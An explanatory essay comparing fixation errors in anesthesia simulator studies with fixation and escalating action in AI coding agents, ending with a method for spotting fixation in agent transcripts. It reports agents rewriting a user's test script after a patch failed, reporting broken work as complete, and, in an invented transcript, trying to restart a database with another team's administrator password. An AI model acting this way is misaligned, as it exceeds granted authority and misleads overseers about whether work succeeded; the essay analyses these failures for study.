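# Fixation and escalating action in AI agents after a failed first hypothesis

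## Fixation in anesthesia and in AI agents

Fixation is the error of keeping an explanation or plan despite evidence that should have changed it. Anesthesiologists have studied it in simulators since the late 1980s, because a wrong diagnosis during an operation can kill a patient in minutes. AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools and read each result before acting again, make an error that looks similar. They settle on a cause, act on it, and continue when the result does not fit, sometimes with more forceful actions than before.

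*On Reducing Fixation Errors* (Ortega and Nasrullah, 2019) describes a healthy middle-aged man who came in for oral surgery. The laryngoscopist passed a breathing tube through his nose and watched it enter the trachea, but the team then found his lungs hard to ventilate. They attributed this to bronchospasm, a tightening of the airways, and stayed with that diagnosis. Nobody considered that the tube might have kinked inside the trachea or that something else might be keeping the air out, and the man died from lack of oxygen.

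*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) describes a less grave case in software. The coding agent OpenHands was working on a fault in Django, a popular framework for building websites. Values that a programmer had picked from a fixed list were coming back as the wrong type. OpenHands reproduced the fault correctly, then looked for its cause in the wrong part of the program. It tried increasingly complex changes to how Django queries the database and validates fields, but the cause was in how the listed values are converted to text. A different agent, Prometheus, fixed the fault with a small change to that behavior and to one conversion function.

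### How an agent works

The model in an agent only produces text. Some of that text is a request for a tool, such as a file search or a test run, and an ordinary program around the model carries out the request. This program, the scaffold (many papers call it a harness), also supplies the model's instructions, memory and limits.

Teaching slides from UT Austin trace one step of the loop, with Claude Fable 5 as the model and Claude Code as the scaffold. The model outputs a request to run the test suite. The scaffold checks the request against its rules and starts the test program, which reports two failures and fourteen passes. This output goes into the model's context, the text from which it produces its next step. Nothing on the disk changes until the scaffold runs a tool. The loop repeats until the model outputs an answer instead of a tool request.

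The transcript records all of this. Majgaonkar and colleagues divide it into thoughts, actions and results, and sort the work into five phases: diagnosis, reproducing the problem, hypothesis and plan, implementation, and verification. If verification fails, the agent repeats the cycle. The agent often states its hypothesis in a sentence about what is causing the fault. The hypothesis can also be implicit, since an agent that opens and edits a single file is acting on the hypothesis that the fault is in that file, whatever it writes.

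A result is disconfirming feedback when it is less likely if the current explanation is true than if it is false. Write $H$ for the explanation and $R$ for the result, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

$$\frac{P(H \mid R)}{P(\neg H \mid R)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(R \mid H)}{P(R \mid \neg H)}$$

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an agent's explanation has an 80 percent chance of being right, which is odds of 4 to 1. The agent edits the code and the test still fails. The chance of that failure might be 30 percent if the explanation is right, because the edit itself can contain a slip, and 95 percent if it is wrong. One failure then lowers the odds to about 1.3 to 1, and a second, after a substantially different edit, lowers them to about 0.4 to 1. So trying again after one failure is reasonable, and a reader of the transcript should not call it fixation. But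 the agent learns nothing from repeating the same edit, which will fail whether the explanation is right or wrong. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), which sorted the failures of three coding tools on 150 issues, describes agents doing almost this, with patch after patch that differed only in a variable name or the position of a condition.

Feedback can also show that a plan is failing without testing the explanation behind it. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) describes a run in which the coding agent SWE-agent issued 183 text-replacement commands on a file called utils.py. All of them failed, and the agent stopped only when it reached its cost limit. Each error message was evidence that the command would not work, but gave no evidence about whether utils.py was the right file to change.

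### Three patterns of fixation

The categories of fixation that anesthesiologists use come from research on control rooms. In 1990 Véronique De Keyser and David Woods described three ways operators fail to revise their understanding of a developing incident. The anesthesiologist David Gaba and his colleagues applied these categories to the operating room, where anesthesiologists call them "this and only this", "everything but this" and "everything is okay".

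In "this and only this" fixation, people consider only one diagnosis or solution. The bronchospasm case is an example. *Fixation bias in healthcare* (2023), a leaflet from the French health authority HAS, describes another, in which an operator keeps attempting a procedure after repeated failures while the patient gets worse. The operator does not notice being stuck, though it may look like stubbornness to anyone watching.

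*DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in agents that closely resembles fixation in anesthesia. Agents were given 120 real bugs from large distributed systems and asked to find the code responsible, but not to fix it. One bug was in ZooKeeper, a program that keeps a group of servers in agreement. After a restart the servers disagreed. The bug report focused on how they elect a leader, but the root cause was largely in a shutdown function that kept an old copy of the database in memory. Two attempts by the same model, GPT-5.3-Codex, began with nearly the same searches. One went deeper into the code that synchronizes the servers and blamed that code. The other also searched for "shutdown" and found the function. Jiang and colleagues call the failure tunnel vision. The failed run's explanation was coherent and based on real clues from the report, which makes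 this pattern hard to notice from inside the run.

"Everything but this" covers cases in which people may consider several explanations but never the right one. Ortega and Nasrullah describe an eight-year-old boy who needed intravenous feeding after an appendectomy. Through a series of errors, the mixture contained ten times the prescribed potassium, and his heart stopped. The team tried hard to resuscitate him but never considered potassium as the cause, and he died. Agents did something similar with a second ZooKeeper bug. In both successful and failed runs, they opened the same server log early on, but in the failed runs they searched it for election messages or read it by line number. They found other, temporary errors and missed the exception that mattered. This case is borderline because an agent that has never had the crucial line in its context has searched badly, and is fixated only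 if it then ignores results that do not fit.

"Everything but this" can look restless, because people try one action after another without success. This makes it easy to confuse with vagabonding, the opposite error to fixation, in which someone jumps between explanations without fully testing any of them. Jenny Rudolph found both errors when she studied how anesthesia residents handle a crisis. A vagabonding doctor may well think of the right diagnosis and drop it untested. Agents also vagabond. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* has a category for runs that abandon an approach after one failure and start on an unrelated one, leaving fragments of different fixes across the code.

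In the "everything is okay" error, people do not acknowledge that there is a problem. An anesthesiologist who blames a low oxygen reading on a badly seated sensor, and investigates no further, is making this error if the reading is accurate. Monitors do give false alarms, so discounting a reading is sometimes correct. Ortega and Nasrullah advise doctors to make a faulty reading the last explanation they consider.

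AI agents make similar errors. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* describes runs in which the agent mistook an explicit test failure for a success and submitted a broken patch. In *LEAF* (2026), a benchmark in which agents control robots, the agents often explained away a small anomaly and reported the task as complete. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), agents look for bugs by using a program. Averaged over 14 agents, 75.4 percent of runs reached the feature that contained the bug, but only 50.0 percent identified the faulty behavior. This gap overstates how often agents misread a failure, because many of them never performed the interaction that exposes the bug. Others triggered the failure but did not recognize it.

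### Fixation in the first simulator studies

Real emergencies in anesthesia are rare, and reports written afterwards are unreliable, so researchers turned to simulation. In *Unplanned incidents during comprehensive anesthesia simulation*, DeAnda and Gaba (1990) reviewed recordings of first- and second-year residents giving anesthesia in a simulated operating room. They found 132 unplanned incidents in 19 simulations, with 3 to 14 in each. They classed 87 as human errors, 27 (20.5 percent) as fixation errors and 4 as equipment failures, and could not establish a cause for the rest. Simulations had 1.4 fixation errors on average and at most three. Most of the incidents were simple, but 36 were critical.

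These were trainees, so their results don't show whether experience solves the problem. Schwid and O'Donnell (1992), in *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents*, tested ten residents, ten faculty anesthesiologists and ten in private practice on a computer program that displayed a patient, the monitors and a choice of treatments. Experience helped with some emergencies. When the breathing tube was in the esophagus instead of the trachea, every experienced doctor made the diagnosis, while two residents misinterpreted the absence of carbon dioxide in the patient's breath. But only 40 percent of the thirty recognized a severe allergic reaction, and 19 of them (63 percent) made a fixation error or failed to revise a plan when the signs contradicted it. At least nine of those 19 were experienced doctors, since only ten of the participants were residents.

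Schwid and O'Donnell also noticed that the doctors who gathered more information during the allergic reaction diagnosed it more often and made fewer mistakes in treating it. Gathering more information may prevent fixation, or better doctors may both gather more information and handle the reaction better.

### Escalating action and handing over

Fixation concerns what someone believes or plans, while escalating action is a response to failure in which they use more resources, apply more force, or exceed their authority.

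Using more resources can simply mean repeating the same approach. In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, issues that an agent failed to solve took on average 3.5 times more steps than those it solved, both because they were harder and because the agent repeated itself. Using more force means taking an action that has larger effects or is harder to undo, such as giving a higher dose of a drug or, for an agent, deleting a database after a restart has not helped. An agent exceeds its authority when, for instance, it uses a password it has come across to change a file it lacks permission to change.

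A poor repair is sometimes hard to distinguish from an overstep. On another Django issue, an agent whose patch had failed the tests rewrote the test script, on the grounds that the new version would "better match real Django usage". This was a poor repair because it discarded evidence against the patch. It was also an overstep if the script belonged to the user and specified what the user wanted, because the agent would then have changed its own assignment.

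Fixation and escalating action can each occur without the other. A doctor fixated on the belief that everything is okay does nothing, and giving a second dose of the right drug for a real bronchospasm is good medicine. Escalating after a failed hypothesis is dangerous because it increases the harm without improving the chance of success.

Handing over means stopping and asking a human for help. Many papers on agents call this "escalation", but it is the opposite of escalating action because the agent gives up control. Psychologists use "escalation of commitment" to mean investing more in a failing course of action because of what has already been invested. This definition includes a motive, which repeated attempts in a transcript are not enough to establish.

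### What the comparison with doctors can and cannot offer

The categories carry over fairly well, and people who study agents have arrived at similar ones under other names. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), which studies language models that diagnose faults in cloud systems, includes the label "anchoring / premature commitment". Annotators apply it when a model had the chance to explore but named fewer than two reasonable alternatives and went straight to a definite cause. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) likewise describes runs in which an agent settles early on one interpretation, in a way that prevents useful revision. Both definitions describe narrowing to one explanation early, which comes before fixation but doesn't always lead to it.

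Research on anesthesia and on AI agents also uses similar study designs. In a simulator, researchers can plant a known cause and watch what people do when their first idea fails. *LEAF* does the same for agents, with 40 robot tasks whose hidden traps an agent cannot get past by repeating its first strategy. In *No simple fix for fixation errors*, Fioratou, Flin and Glavin (2010) worked with insight problems, laboratory puzzles that psychologists use to induce fixation and to look for ways out of it. *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) takes a similar approach with coding agents, examining runs in which a bug-locating tool had given the agent the wrong place to look. In 23 of 40 such runs, the agent kept its main edit where the tool had pointed, and in the other 17 it moved elsewhere. Thirteen of the 17 passed the official tests, but so did nine of the 23, so staying at the suggested place was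 not always a mistake.

Medicine also offers possible remedies for fixation, including second opinions and crisis resource management. According to Unbound Medicine's *Safety in Anesthesia*, Gaba adapted this team training from aviation in the early 1990s.

Rates of fixation in anesthesia cannot be applied to AI agents. They cannot even be compared with each other, because the 20.5 percent in DeAnda and Gaba is a share of incidents and the 63 percent in Schwid and O'Donnell is a share of doctors. The figures for agents are also hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues report that only 26 of 124 runs ended with a diagnosis outside the first two source files the agent had opened, and take this as a sign that agents rarely revise. But many of the other runs had started in the right place. Only 9 of the 80 successful runs ended with a diagnosis outside the first two files, compared with 17 of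 the 44 unsuccessful ones.

Similar behavior also doesn't prove a shared cause. HAS lists stress, noise, alarms, fatigue and team conflict among the factors that contribute to fixation in hospitals. An agent does not get tired, but its context includes its earlier reasoning and failed attempts at every step, and those might hold it to its first idea. Researchers can test this directly in agents, though not with patients, by giving the same task to a fresh copy that has not seen the failure. In *LEAF*, agents that kept their history consistently did better than those that retried without it. Telling the strongest agents the hidden cause removed most of their errors, so the problem, at least on those tasks, was mainly in diagnosis.

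## How 39 anesthesia residents handled a failed first diagnosis

Jenny Rudolph followed the reasoning of 39 anesthesia residents from one diagnosis to the next as each faced the same emergency. The simulator studies of the early 1990s had counted fixation errors but had not tracked each doctor's reasoning this way. Only seven of Rudolph's residents solved the emergency, and more of the others failed by vagabonding than by fixation.

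The project reported in *Into the big muddy and out again* (Rudolph, 2003) originally aimed to reduce fixation. Rudolph worked with anesthesia faculty at Harvard Medical School to develop a technique against it and a program for teaching the technique, and tested both. The types of problem solving described below came from a later part of the project, after Rudolph had revised the theory and some of the measures.

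### The patient and the blocked tube

In a fully equipped and staffed operating room, an anesthesiologist takes over the care of a computer-controlled mannequin. It represents a 29-year-old woman who urgently needs an appendectomy. The machine that breathes for her is straining, her breath sounds are faint, and her blood oxygen is falling. Mucus she exhaled has partly plugged the breathing tube, and too little air gets through to keep her alive.

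Many other things could cause the same trouble. *Doing System Dynamics Collaboratively w/Social Scientists*, a set of slides by Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, lists bronchospasm, a ventilator fault, a severe allergic reaction, a collapsed lung, a kinked tube, too little anesthetic, and malignant hyperthermia (a dangerous reaction to some anesthetic drugs). The scenario contains evidence against every plausible explanation except the blocked tube. Treating the wrong condition brings no lasting improvement, so a resident who completes the treatment and checks the result gets evidence against that diagnosis.

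The residents were well into their training, came from several teaching hospitals, and took part in simulator sessions that their programs required. Rudolph tracked what they said about diagnoses, treatments and tests as they worked, and afterwards reviewed the video with them. The transcripts showed each doctor's words alongside the actions taken and the patient's vital signs.

An excerpt in the slides covers one minute of a doctor treating a patient for bronchospasm. The patient has a history of asthma, so bronchospasm is a sensible first diagnosis. The doctor has already given an inhaled drug through the breathing tube, and now orders epinephrine and turns up the anesthetic gas. A colleague listens to the chest and hears no breath sounds, and the pressure needed to push air in remains high. When the surgeon asks whether it is bronchospasm, the doctor thinks so and adds that the patient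 is "just starting to turn the corner", although her oxygen saturation has just dropped from 89 to 88 percent.

The slides show another doctor's 26-minute timeline with eight diagnoses, including bronchospasm, a misplaced tube, a collapsed lung and the blocked tube. The patient's oxygen saturation stayed between 97 and 99 percent for the first 14 minutes, then fell to 91 percent by the end. For the first half of the case, the doctor could therefore learn little from the oxygen reading about whether a treatment was working.

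### Four ways of handling the problem

Rudolph sorted the residents into four modes. The figures below come from *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008). Except in the first two rows, they are averages for the residents in each mode.

| | Stalled | Fixated | Vagabonding | Adaptive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Residents | 2 | 11 | 17 | 9 |
| Residents who solved the problem | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
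| Different diagnoses considered | 1.5 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Times they considered their favorite diagnosis | 3.0 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Different treatment steps for a diagnosis | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

The last row depends on the treatment algorithms that anesthesiologists learn for each common diagnosis. Each algorithm is a sequence that combines treatments with diagnostic tests. The algorithms for the four diagnoses that residents considered most often had about four steps each. The more steps a doctor completes, the more they learn about whether the diagnosis is right.

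The two stalled residents could not form a diagnosis they trusted enough to act on. Because they did little, they got little new information that might have suggested a better one.

Fixated residents quickly found a plausible diagnosis and stuck to it. They thought of nearly four others on average, but looked at them only briefly before returning to the favorite. Most kept repeating the same treatment instead of moving on to the next step, so they could consider one diagnosis ten times and still complete only two different steps for it.

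Vagabonding residents thought of many possible diagnoses and usually had a plausible reason for each. They carried out at most one treatment or test for a diagnosis before moving to another.

Adaptive residents worked through the algorithm for a diagnosis, used the results to rule it out, and moved on to another. They also changed treatments within a diagnosis.

Rudolph's figures show that considering more alternatives, the usual advice against fixation at the time, is not enough. The vagabonding residents considered 6.1 diagnoses on average and the adaptive residents 5.0, yet none of the 17 vagabonding residents solved the problem. The two groups returned to their favorite diagnosis about equally often. They differed much more in the number of treatment steps, which averaged 1.5 for the vagabonding residents and 3.6 for the adaptive ones. Given the spread within each group, the gap in diagnoses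 is about two standard errors and the gap in steps almost nine. The figures are therefore weak evidence that considering many diagnoses does harm, but they do show that it did not make up for a lack of testing.

The right help also depends on the failure. A colleague who suggested the blocked tube might have helped a fixated resident, but a vagabonding resident who had already thought of it needed someone to insist on checking.

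### A model of acting, interpreting and cultivating

Rudolph then worked with J. Bradley Morrison and John Carroll to explain how the same situation could produce such different behavior. *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving* (Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll, 2009) presents their model, a set of equations for a single doctor who holds a leading diagnosis, collects evidence about it, and slowly develops an alternative. The equations here come from the 2007 and 2008 drafts, where they are the same.

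Acting comes first. Let $A$ be the share of the treatment algorithm that the doctor has completed for the leading diagnosis. It starts at 0 and approaches 1, quickly at first and then more slowly:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{1-A}{8}$$

Time is in minutes. Each step uncovers more evidence, which the authors call cues. The variable $C$ measures what the cues indicate on a scale from 0 (the diagnosis is wrong) to 1 (it is right):

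$$C = S + A\,(D - S)$$

Here $D$ is 1 if the leading diagnosis is correct and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is how plausible the diagnosis seemed when the doctor adopted it. The cues add nothing to that first impression until the doctor starts completing steps, and they show whether the diagnosis is correct once the algorithm is complete. The doctor doesn't know $D$ and can learn about it only by acting.

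Interpretation is where fixation can enter. Let $P$ be the current plausibility of the leading diagnosis, also between 0 and 1. The weight $W$ that the doctor gives to cues falls as $P$ rises:

$$W = (1-P)^k$$

The exponent $k$ sets how strongly belief reduces attention to evidence. If $k$ is 0, the doctor always gives cues full weight. If $k$ is 1, a doctor who is 80 percent convinced gives them a weight of only 20 percent. The doctor then forms an impression $N$, a weighted average of the cues and the belief that the diagnosis is correct, and moves toward it over about two minutes:

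$$N = WC + (1-W), \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = \frac{N-P}{2}$$

These two equations form a loop. A rise in plausibility lowers the weight on cues, which makes the next impression more favorable and raises plausibility again. Under Bayes' rule, a strong belief also takes more evidence to overturn, but it doesn't change how much the evidence counts. In this model the belief also reduces the weight of the evidence, so the doctor in effect counts the belief twice.

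The third process is cultivating an alternative. Its plausibility $Q$ starts at 0 and grows while the problem remains unsolved:

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = \min(1,\; 2-2P)\times\frac{1-Q}{4}$$

The first factor slows this growth once the leading diagnosis is more than 50 percent plausible, and would stop it at 100 percent. When $Q$ overtakes $P$, the doctor switches to the alternative as the leading diagnosis. It keeps its current plausibility, which also becomes the new $S$. $A$ and $Q$ go back to 0, and the doctor begins the new algorithm while another alternative starts to form.

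Morrison and his colleagues assume that every doctor thinks of diagnoses in the same order, with the first three wrong and the fourth right. This matches the most common order among the residents. Because the order is fixed, it cannot explain differences between runs.

### A run that ends in fixation

Set $k$ to 1 and start with a wrong diagnosis at a plausibility of 0.5. After two minutes the doctor has completed 22 percent of the algorithm and the cues have fallen to 0.39, which is mild evidence against the diagnosis. But plausibility has risen to 0.68, so the weight on cues is only 0.32. The doctor's new impression is

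$$N = 0.32 \times 0.39 + 0.68 \approx 0.80$$

The doctor has turned unfavorable evidence into a favorable impression, and plausibility keeps rising. The rest of the run goes as follows.

| Minute | Algorithm completed | Cues | Weight on cues | Plausibility of leading diagnosis | Plausibility of alternative |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 22% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
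| 4 | 39% | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 71% | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 25 | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

By minute 25, about the length of the simulator scenario, the cues are almost as unfavorable as they can be and the doctor is 93 percent convinced of the leading diagnosis. The alternative has become more plausible throughout, but it has never led, so the doctor has not tested it.

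A little algebra shows that no evidence could have changed this course. With $k$ equal to 1, the equations for interpretation reduce to

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = \frac{C\,(1-P)}{2}$$

Neither $C$ nor $1-P$ can be negative, so plausibility can rise or stay the same but never fall. Even the strongest possible evidence against the diagnosis only stops its plausibility from rising. At this setting, the formula for weighing cues produces fixation by itself.

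The authors describe the first diagnosis as always preferred, which is true for the 25 minutes they show. But if the equations are run for longer, its plausibility levels off at about 0.93 while the alternative's keeps growing slowly and overtakes it at about minute 50, which is too late for a patient short of oxygen.

### A run that ends with the right diagnosis

Now set $k$ to 0.5 and leave everything else unchanged. After two minutes the cues are again at 0.39, because they depend only on what the doctor has done. Plausibility is 0.58 this time and the weight on cues is 0.65, which gives an impression of

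$$N = 0.65 \times 0.39 + 0.35 \approx 0.60$$

This is still more favorable than the evidence warrants, but the loop is weaker, and the growing evidence soon overcomes it. The plausibility of the first diagnosis peaks shortly before minute three and then declines, and the alternative overtakes it about a minute later. The second and third diagnoses follow the same pattern.

| Diagnosis | Taken up at minute | Plausibility at that point | Highest plausibility | Dropped at minute | Algorithm completed |
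|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First (wrong) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 3.9 | 39% |
| Second (wrong) | 3.9 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 9.2 | 48% |
| Third (wrong) | 9.2 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15.2 | 53% |
| Fourth (right) | 15.2 | 0.63 | 0.96 at minute 25 | not dropped | 71% at minute 25 |

Every diagnosis gains plausibility at first, even if it is wrong. Morrison and his colleagues call this the diagnosis's "honeymoon period", and it gives the doctor time to carry out a few steps before judging the result. When the fourth diagnosis, which is correct, becomes the leading one, the cues support it and the loop now helps the doctor, making the diagnosis secure before an alternative can displace it.

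The doctor in this run is biased throughout and loses 15 minutes to three wrong diagnoses as a result. The doctor also starts each new diagnosis somewhat more confident than the last, before testing it, because an alternative becomes more plausible just because time passes while the problem persists.

### Why a diagnosis needs some protection

Lowering $k$ too far can make a doctor drop the right diagnosis along with the wrong ones. When Morrison and his colleagues set $k$ to 0.15, the doctor gave almost full weight to the cues and dropped the first three diagnoses, which were wrong, more quickly than before. But the doctor also dropped the fourth, which was right. Its plausibility was rising, but the doctor had completed few steps and the confirming evidence had not yet arrived, so the next alternative overtook it. The doctor became a vagabond, continually switching from one wrong diagnosis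 to another.

In *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking*, Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2007) argue that some self-reinforcement is useful because evidence arrives only when someone acts, and acting takes time. In their model, a doctor needs about eight minutes to get through most of an algorithm but only about two to revise an opinion. A doctor who judges a diagnosis entirely by the first evidence will abandon it before the informative results come in. The authors conclude that "a little bit of fixation is essential" when early cues are ambiguous. *From the Archives*, a later summary of the published article, describes confirmation bias as helpful for the same reason.

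Acting faster also kept the vagabonding doctor from rejecting the correct diagnosis. The time constant for acting is eight minutes in the standard run. When it was cut to less than about seven, with $k$ still at 0.15 and nothing else changed, the doctor recognized the fourth diagnosis as correct and kept it. Above that, the doctor rejected it. Confirming evidence arrived sooner when the doctor acted faster, so the diagnosis needed less bias to protect it.

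The speed at which alternatives gain plausibility also matters. If they gain it very quickly, the doctor has to act very fast to avoid vagabonding, and a somewhat higher $k$ does not help much. If they gain it more slowly, a small increase in $k$ gives the doctor much more time. The later slides add the boundary with fixation, which appears at $k$ between about 0.8 and 1, depending on these speeds. The doctor succeeds across a wide range between vagabonding and fixation.

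These results support persistence more strongly than they support bias. In the model, a diagnosis receives further tests only while it is the doctor's favorite, so the doctor must believe in it to keep testing it. But a resident could decide to finish the next two steps for a blocked tube before considering anything else, while remaining quite unsure that the tube is blocked. That would give the diagnosis time to be tested without distorting any evidence. The run with faster action also supports this, since the doctor succeeded there without becoming more biased.

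The authors rejected a model in which the doctor holds every possible diagnosis at once and updates them all by Bayes' rule, because they judged it beyond human capacity. They also rejected a model with only one hypothesis at a time, because more than half of Rudolph's residents compared diagnoses. Their compromise, a model with one leading diagnosis and one alternative, is reasonable for a doctor under pressure, but the case for self-reinforcement depends partly on that choice. An ideal reasoner who tracked all the diagnoses could choose the most informative test without first favoring one.

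Because of the same trade-off, training that reduces fixation too much may produce more vagabonds. The researchers expect vagabonding to be most likely when the matter is urgent, evidence arrives slowly, many explanations are plausible, and the person is inexperienced or the problem is new. To counter it, they suggest developing alternatives more slowly, acting with more confidence, and holding a diagnosis long enough for the evidence to appear. The study did not test whether any of these measures helps real doctors.

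### What the study can support

Rudolph sorted the residents into four modes by how they reasoned and acted, including how many diagnoses they raised and how far they pursued them. The modes were therefore bound to differ on counts of the same behavior. The statistically significant differences between their averages confirm that the sorting was consistent, but do not show that doctors naturally fall into these four groups. A new set of residents, sorted by people who did not know the outcome, would be a better test.

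The finding about who solved the problem is less circular. Two of the nine adaptive residents did not solve it, so success cannot have been the only criterion for the adaptive group. All seven residents who did solve it were adaptive, and the chance of that would be about two in a million if solving the problem were unrelated to a resident's mode. This doesn't establish what caused what. Taking more steps may have led residents to the answer. Residents who understood airway problems better may also have known both which steps to take and what a blocked tube looks like. And residents who suspected the right cause would have had a reason to keep going, because their results were encouraging.

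According to the text of the 2008 draft, nine residents correctly diagnosed the problem, but its table shows seven who resolved it. Two may have reached the diagnosis but not cleared the tube in time, or the draft may have used the size of the adaptive group as the number of correct diagnoses. Seven is the safer figure for solving the problem, and either way at least 30 of the 39 residents failed to diagnose it.

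These results come from one scenario, and performance can depend heavily on the emergency, as it did in *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents*. Rudolph's scenario had many plausible diagnoses and a cause that could present in different ways, conditions that favor vagabonding. That 17 residents vagabonded and 11 fixated is therefore weak evidence of which error is more common in operating rooms. Only two residents stalled, too few to support any conclusion about that group.

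The model can't settle these questions, because the authors built it from the same data. They chose the eight-minute pace of acting to match the number of steps and diagnoses in Rudolph's records, and they chose the formula for the weight on cues because earlier research did not provide one. The model reproduces the modes, which shows that this mechanism could produce them, but other mechanisms could too. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that slowing down the search for new diagnoses also produces fixation, and that the data are too limited to choose between the possible models.

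An early version of the model, in slides by Morrison and colleagues, had three adjustable settings instead of one. The fixating and adaptive doctors discounted evidence equally strongly and differed only in their initial confidence in a new diagnosis, which was 0.75 for the fixating doctor and 0.5 for the adaptive one. Both versions of the model produce a doctor who sticks to a wrong diagnosis, but they suggest different remedies. A doctor who starts out too confident should be slower to believe the first idea. If the problem is discounting, even a modest first belief can grow into fixation, so the doctor needs help reading the results.

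The model also leaves out much of what happens in an operating room. The patient's condition does not change, nobody else is in the room, and the doctor has no emotions. Completing an algorithm always reveals whether the diagnosis is right, so the model's evidence is more reliable than real evidence. The equations therefore don't represent a resident who has good reason to abandon the correct diagnosis after a misleading test result.

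Rudolph's counts are useful without the model. Anyone with a record of words and actions, such as an agent's transcript, can count the explanations someone considers, the times they return to the favorite, and the different steps they take to test it. With only the first two counts, it would have been hard to tell the vagabonds from the residents who solved the problem.

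## How to identify fixation in an agent's transcript

To identify fixation, a reader first writes down the agent's current hypothesis, then finds the evidence point, the step at which the agent has seen enough evidence to rule out its current course. The reader then labels each later action by how it relates to the hypothesis. A long run of failed attempts is not enough to show fixation, because each attempt may have been sensible given what the agent had seen.

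The transcript below is invented. A nightly job that copies sales records into a shared database has started to fail. The agent is allowed to edit the job and its settings and to read the database's load monitor, but it has no authority over the database. The database has moved to a new machine, and the job fails because it still uses the old address.

| Step | Action | Result | Label |
|---:|---|---|---|
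| 1 | Reads the job's log | Connection timed out after 30 seconds | Before the hypothesis |
| 2 | Writes that the database is overloaded, raises the time limit to 120 seconds and runs the job | Timed out | Hypothesis stated and tested |
| 3 | Runs the job again | Timed out | Exact repeat |
| 4 | Opens the load monitor | Database almost idle | Discriminating test (evidence point) |
| 5 | Writes that the monitor is probably out of date, raises the limit to 600 seconds and runs the job | Timed out | Adjustment |
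| 6 | Divides the records into smaller batches and runs the job | Timed out before the first batch | Adjustment |
| 7 | Runs the job again | Timed out before the first batch | Exact repeat |
| 8 | Adds a pause between batches and runs the job | Timed out before the first batch | Adjustment |
| 9 | Tries to restart the database with an administrator's password from another team's files | Refused | Riskier action |
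| 10 | Compares the job's database address with the one on the load monitor | The addresses differ | Strategy switch |
| 11 | Enters the new address and runs the job | Connects, but the new machine rejects the job's account | Discriminating test |
| 12 | Asks the database administrators to add the account | Run ends | Handover |

### Writing down the hypothesis

The agent states its hypothesis at step 2, but many transcripts are less explicit. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a research agent that spent 83 percent of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. The paper proposes a registry in which every change of belief must cite evidence. Without such a registry, a reader has to infer the hypothesis from the agent's actions, and should write it down before reading on. The hypothesis has to be specific enough for some result to count against it. "The database is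 too busy to accept connections" is specific enough, but "something is wrong with the connection" would fit almost any failure.

A more detailed method is to label the reasoning at every step. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, had a model mark each step of a scientific agent's work as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, update or commitment, then link the steps that depended on each other. In 68 percent of transcripts, the agent obtained a result and went on without using it. The share was 82 percent in tasks that mainly required following a known procedure and 60 percent in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses. An agent can often ignore a routine result without harm, so unused evidence points to fixation only when it counts against the current hypothesis.

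### Marking the evidence point

The evidence point is easiest to mark when researchers have planted the problem themselves. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave coding agents repair tasks with obstacles such as a folder they had no permission to change. For each obstacle the researchers listed in advance what an agent must have seen before its evidence was sufficient. With the locked folder, a refused edit was only the first sign. The agent also had to see who owned the folder or have an attempt to change its permissions refused. If $q(t)$ is 1 when the agent has seen everything on the list by step $t$, and 0 otherwise, the evidence point is

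$$t^* = \min\{t : q(t)=1\}$$

Ordinary transcripts come without such a list, and evidence against an explanation usually builds up gradually. A reader can instead estimate the odds and choose a threshold beforehand, say 20 percent. Suppose the overload hypothesis has an 80 percent chance of being right at step 2, which is odds of 4 to 1. A longer time limit would probably have let the job connect to a busy database, so the timeout is perhaps five times likelier if the hypothesis is false. The idle load monitor at step 4 might also be five times likelier if it is false. Each result divides the odds by five:

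$$\frac{4}{5}=0.8 \;\rightarrow\; \frac{0.8}{1.8}\approx 44\%, \qquad \frac{0.8}{5}=0.16 \;\rightarrow\; \frac{0.16}{1.16}\approx 14\%$$

The evidence point is therefore step 4. The monitor's reading counts in full because it is independent of the failed run. The rerun at step 3 does not justify another factor of five, because whatever stopped the job at step 2 would probably stop it again a minute later. Counting the rerun as independent evidence would put the evidence point at step 3, one step too early.

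These factors are judgements, so it helps to vary them. With a factor of three instead of five, the hypothesis would still have a 31 percent chance after step 4, and the evidence point would come later. If reasonable estimates lead to different verdicts on fixation, the case is unclear.

Only results the agent has received count toward the evidence point, even if the reader knows the real cause. It also helps to note how the agent responded to them. Among the failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 68 (72 percent) contained evidence against the mistaken belief or action before the failure became visible. The agents never mentioned the evidence in 41 of these runs, acknowledged it but carried on unchanged in 19, and acted on it in only 7. At step 5 of the invented transcript, the agent mentions the monitor's reading and explains it away. The doubt is reasonable because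 monitors can lag, but the agent never checks whether this one is lagging.

### Labelling the later actions

An exact repeat is a call to the same tool with the same arguments. Chen and colleagues count repeats this way, which a program can do. But an agent that reruns a test after a new edit also repeats a command, even though it is checking something new. A human reader should label a call an exact repeat only if nothing relevant has changed since the agent last made it.

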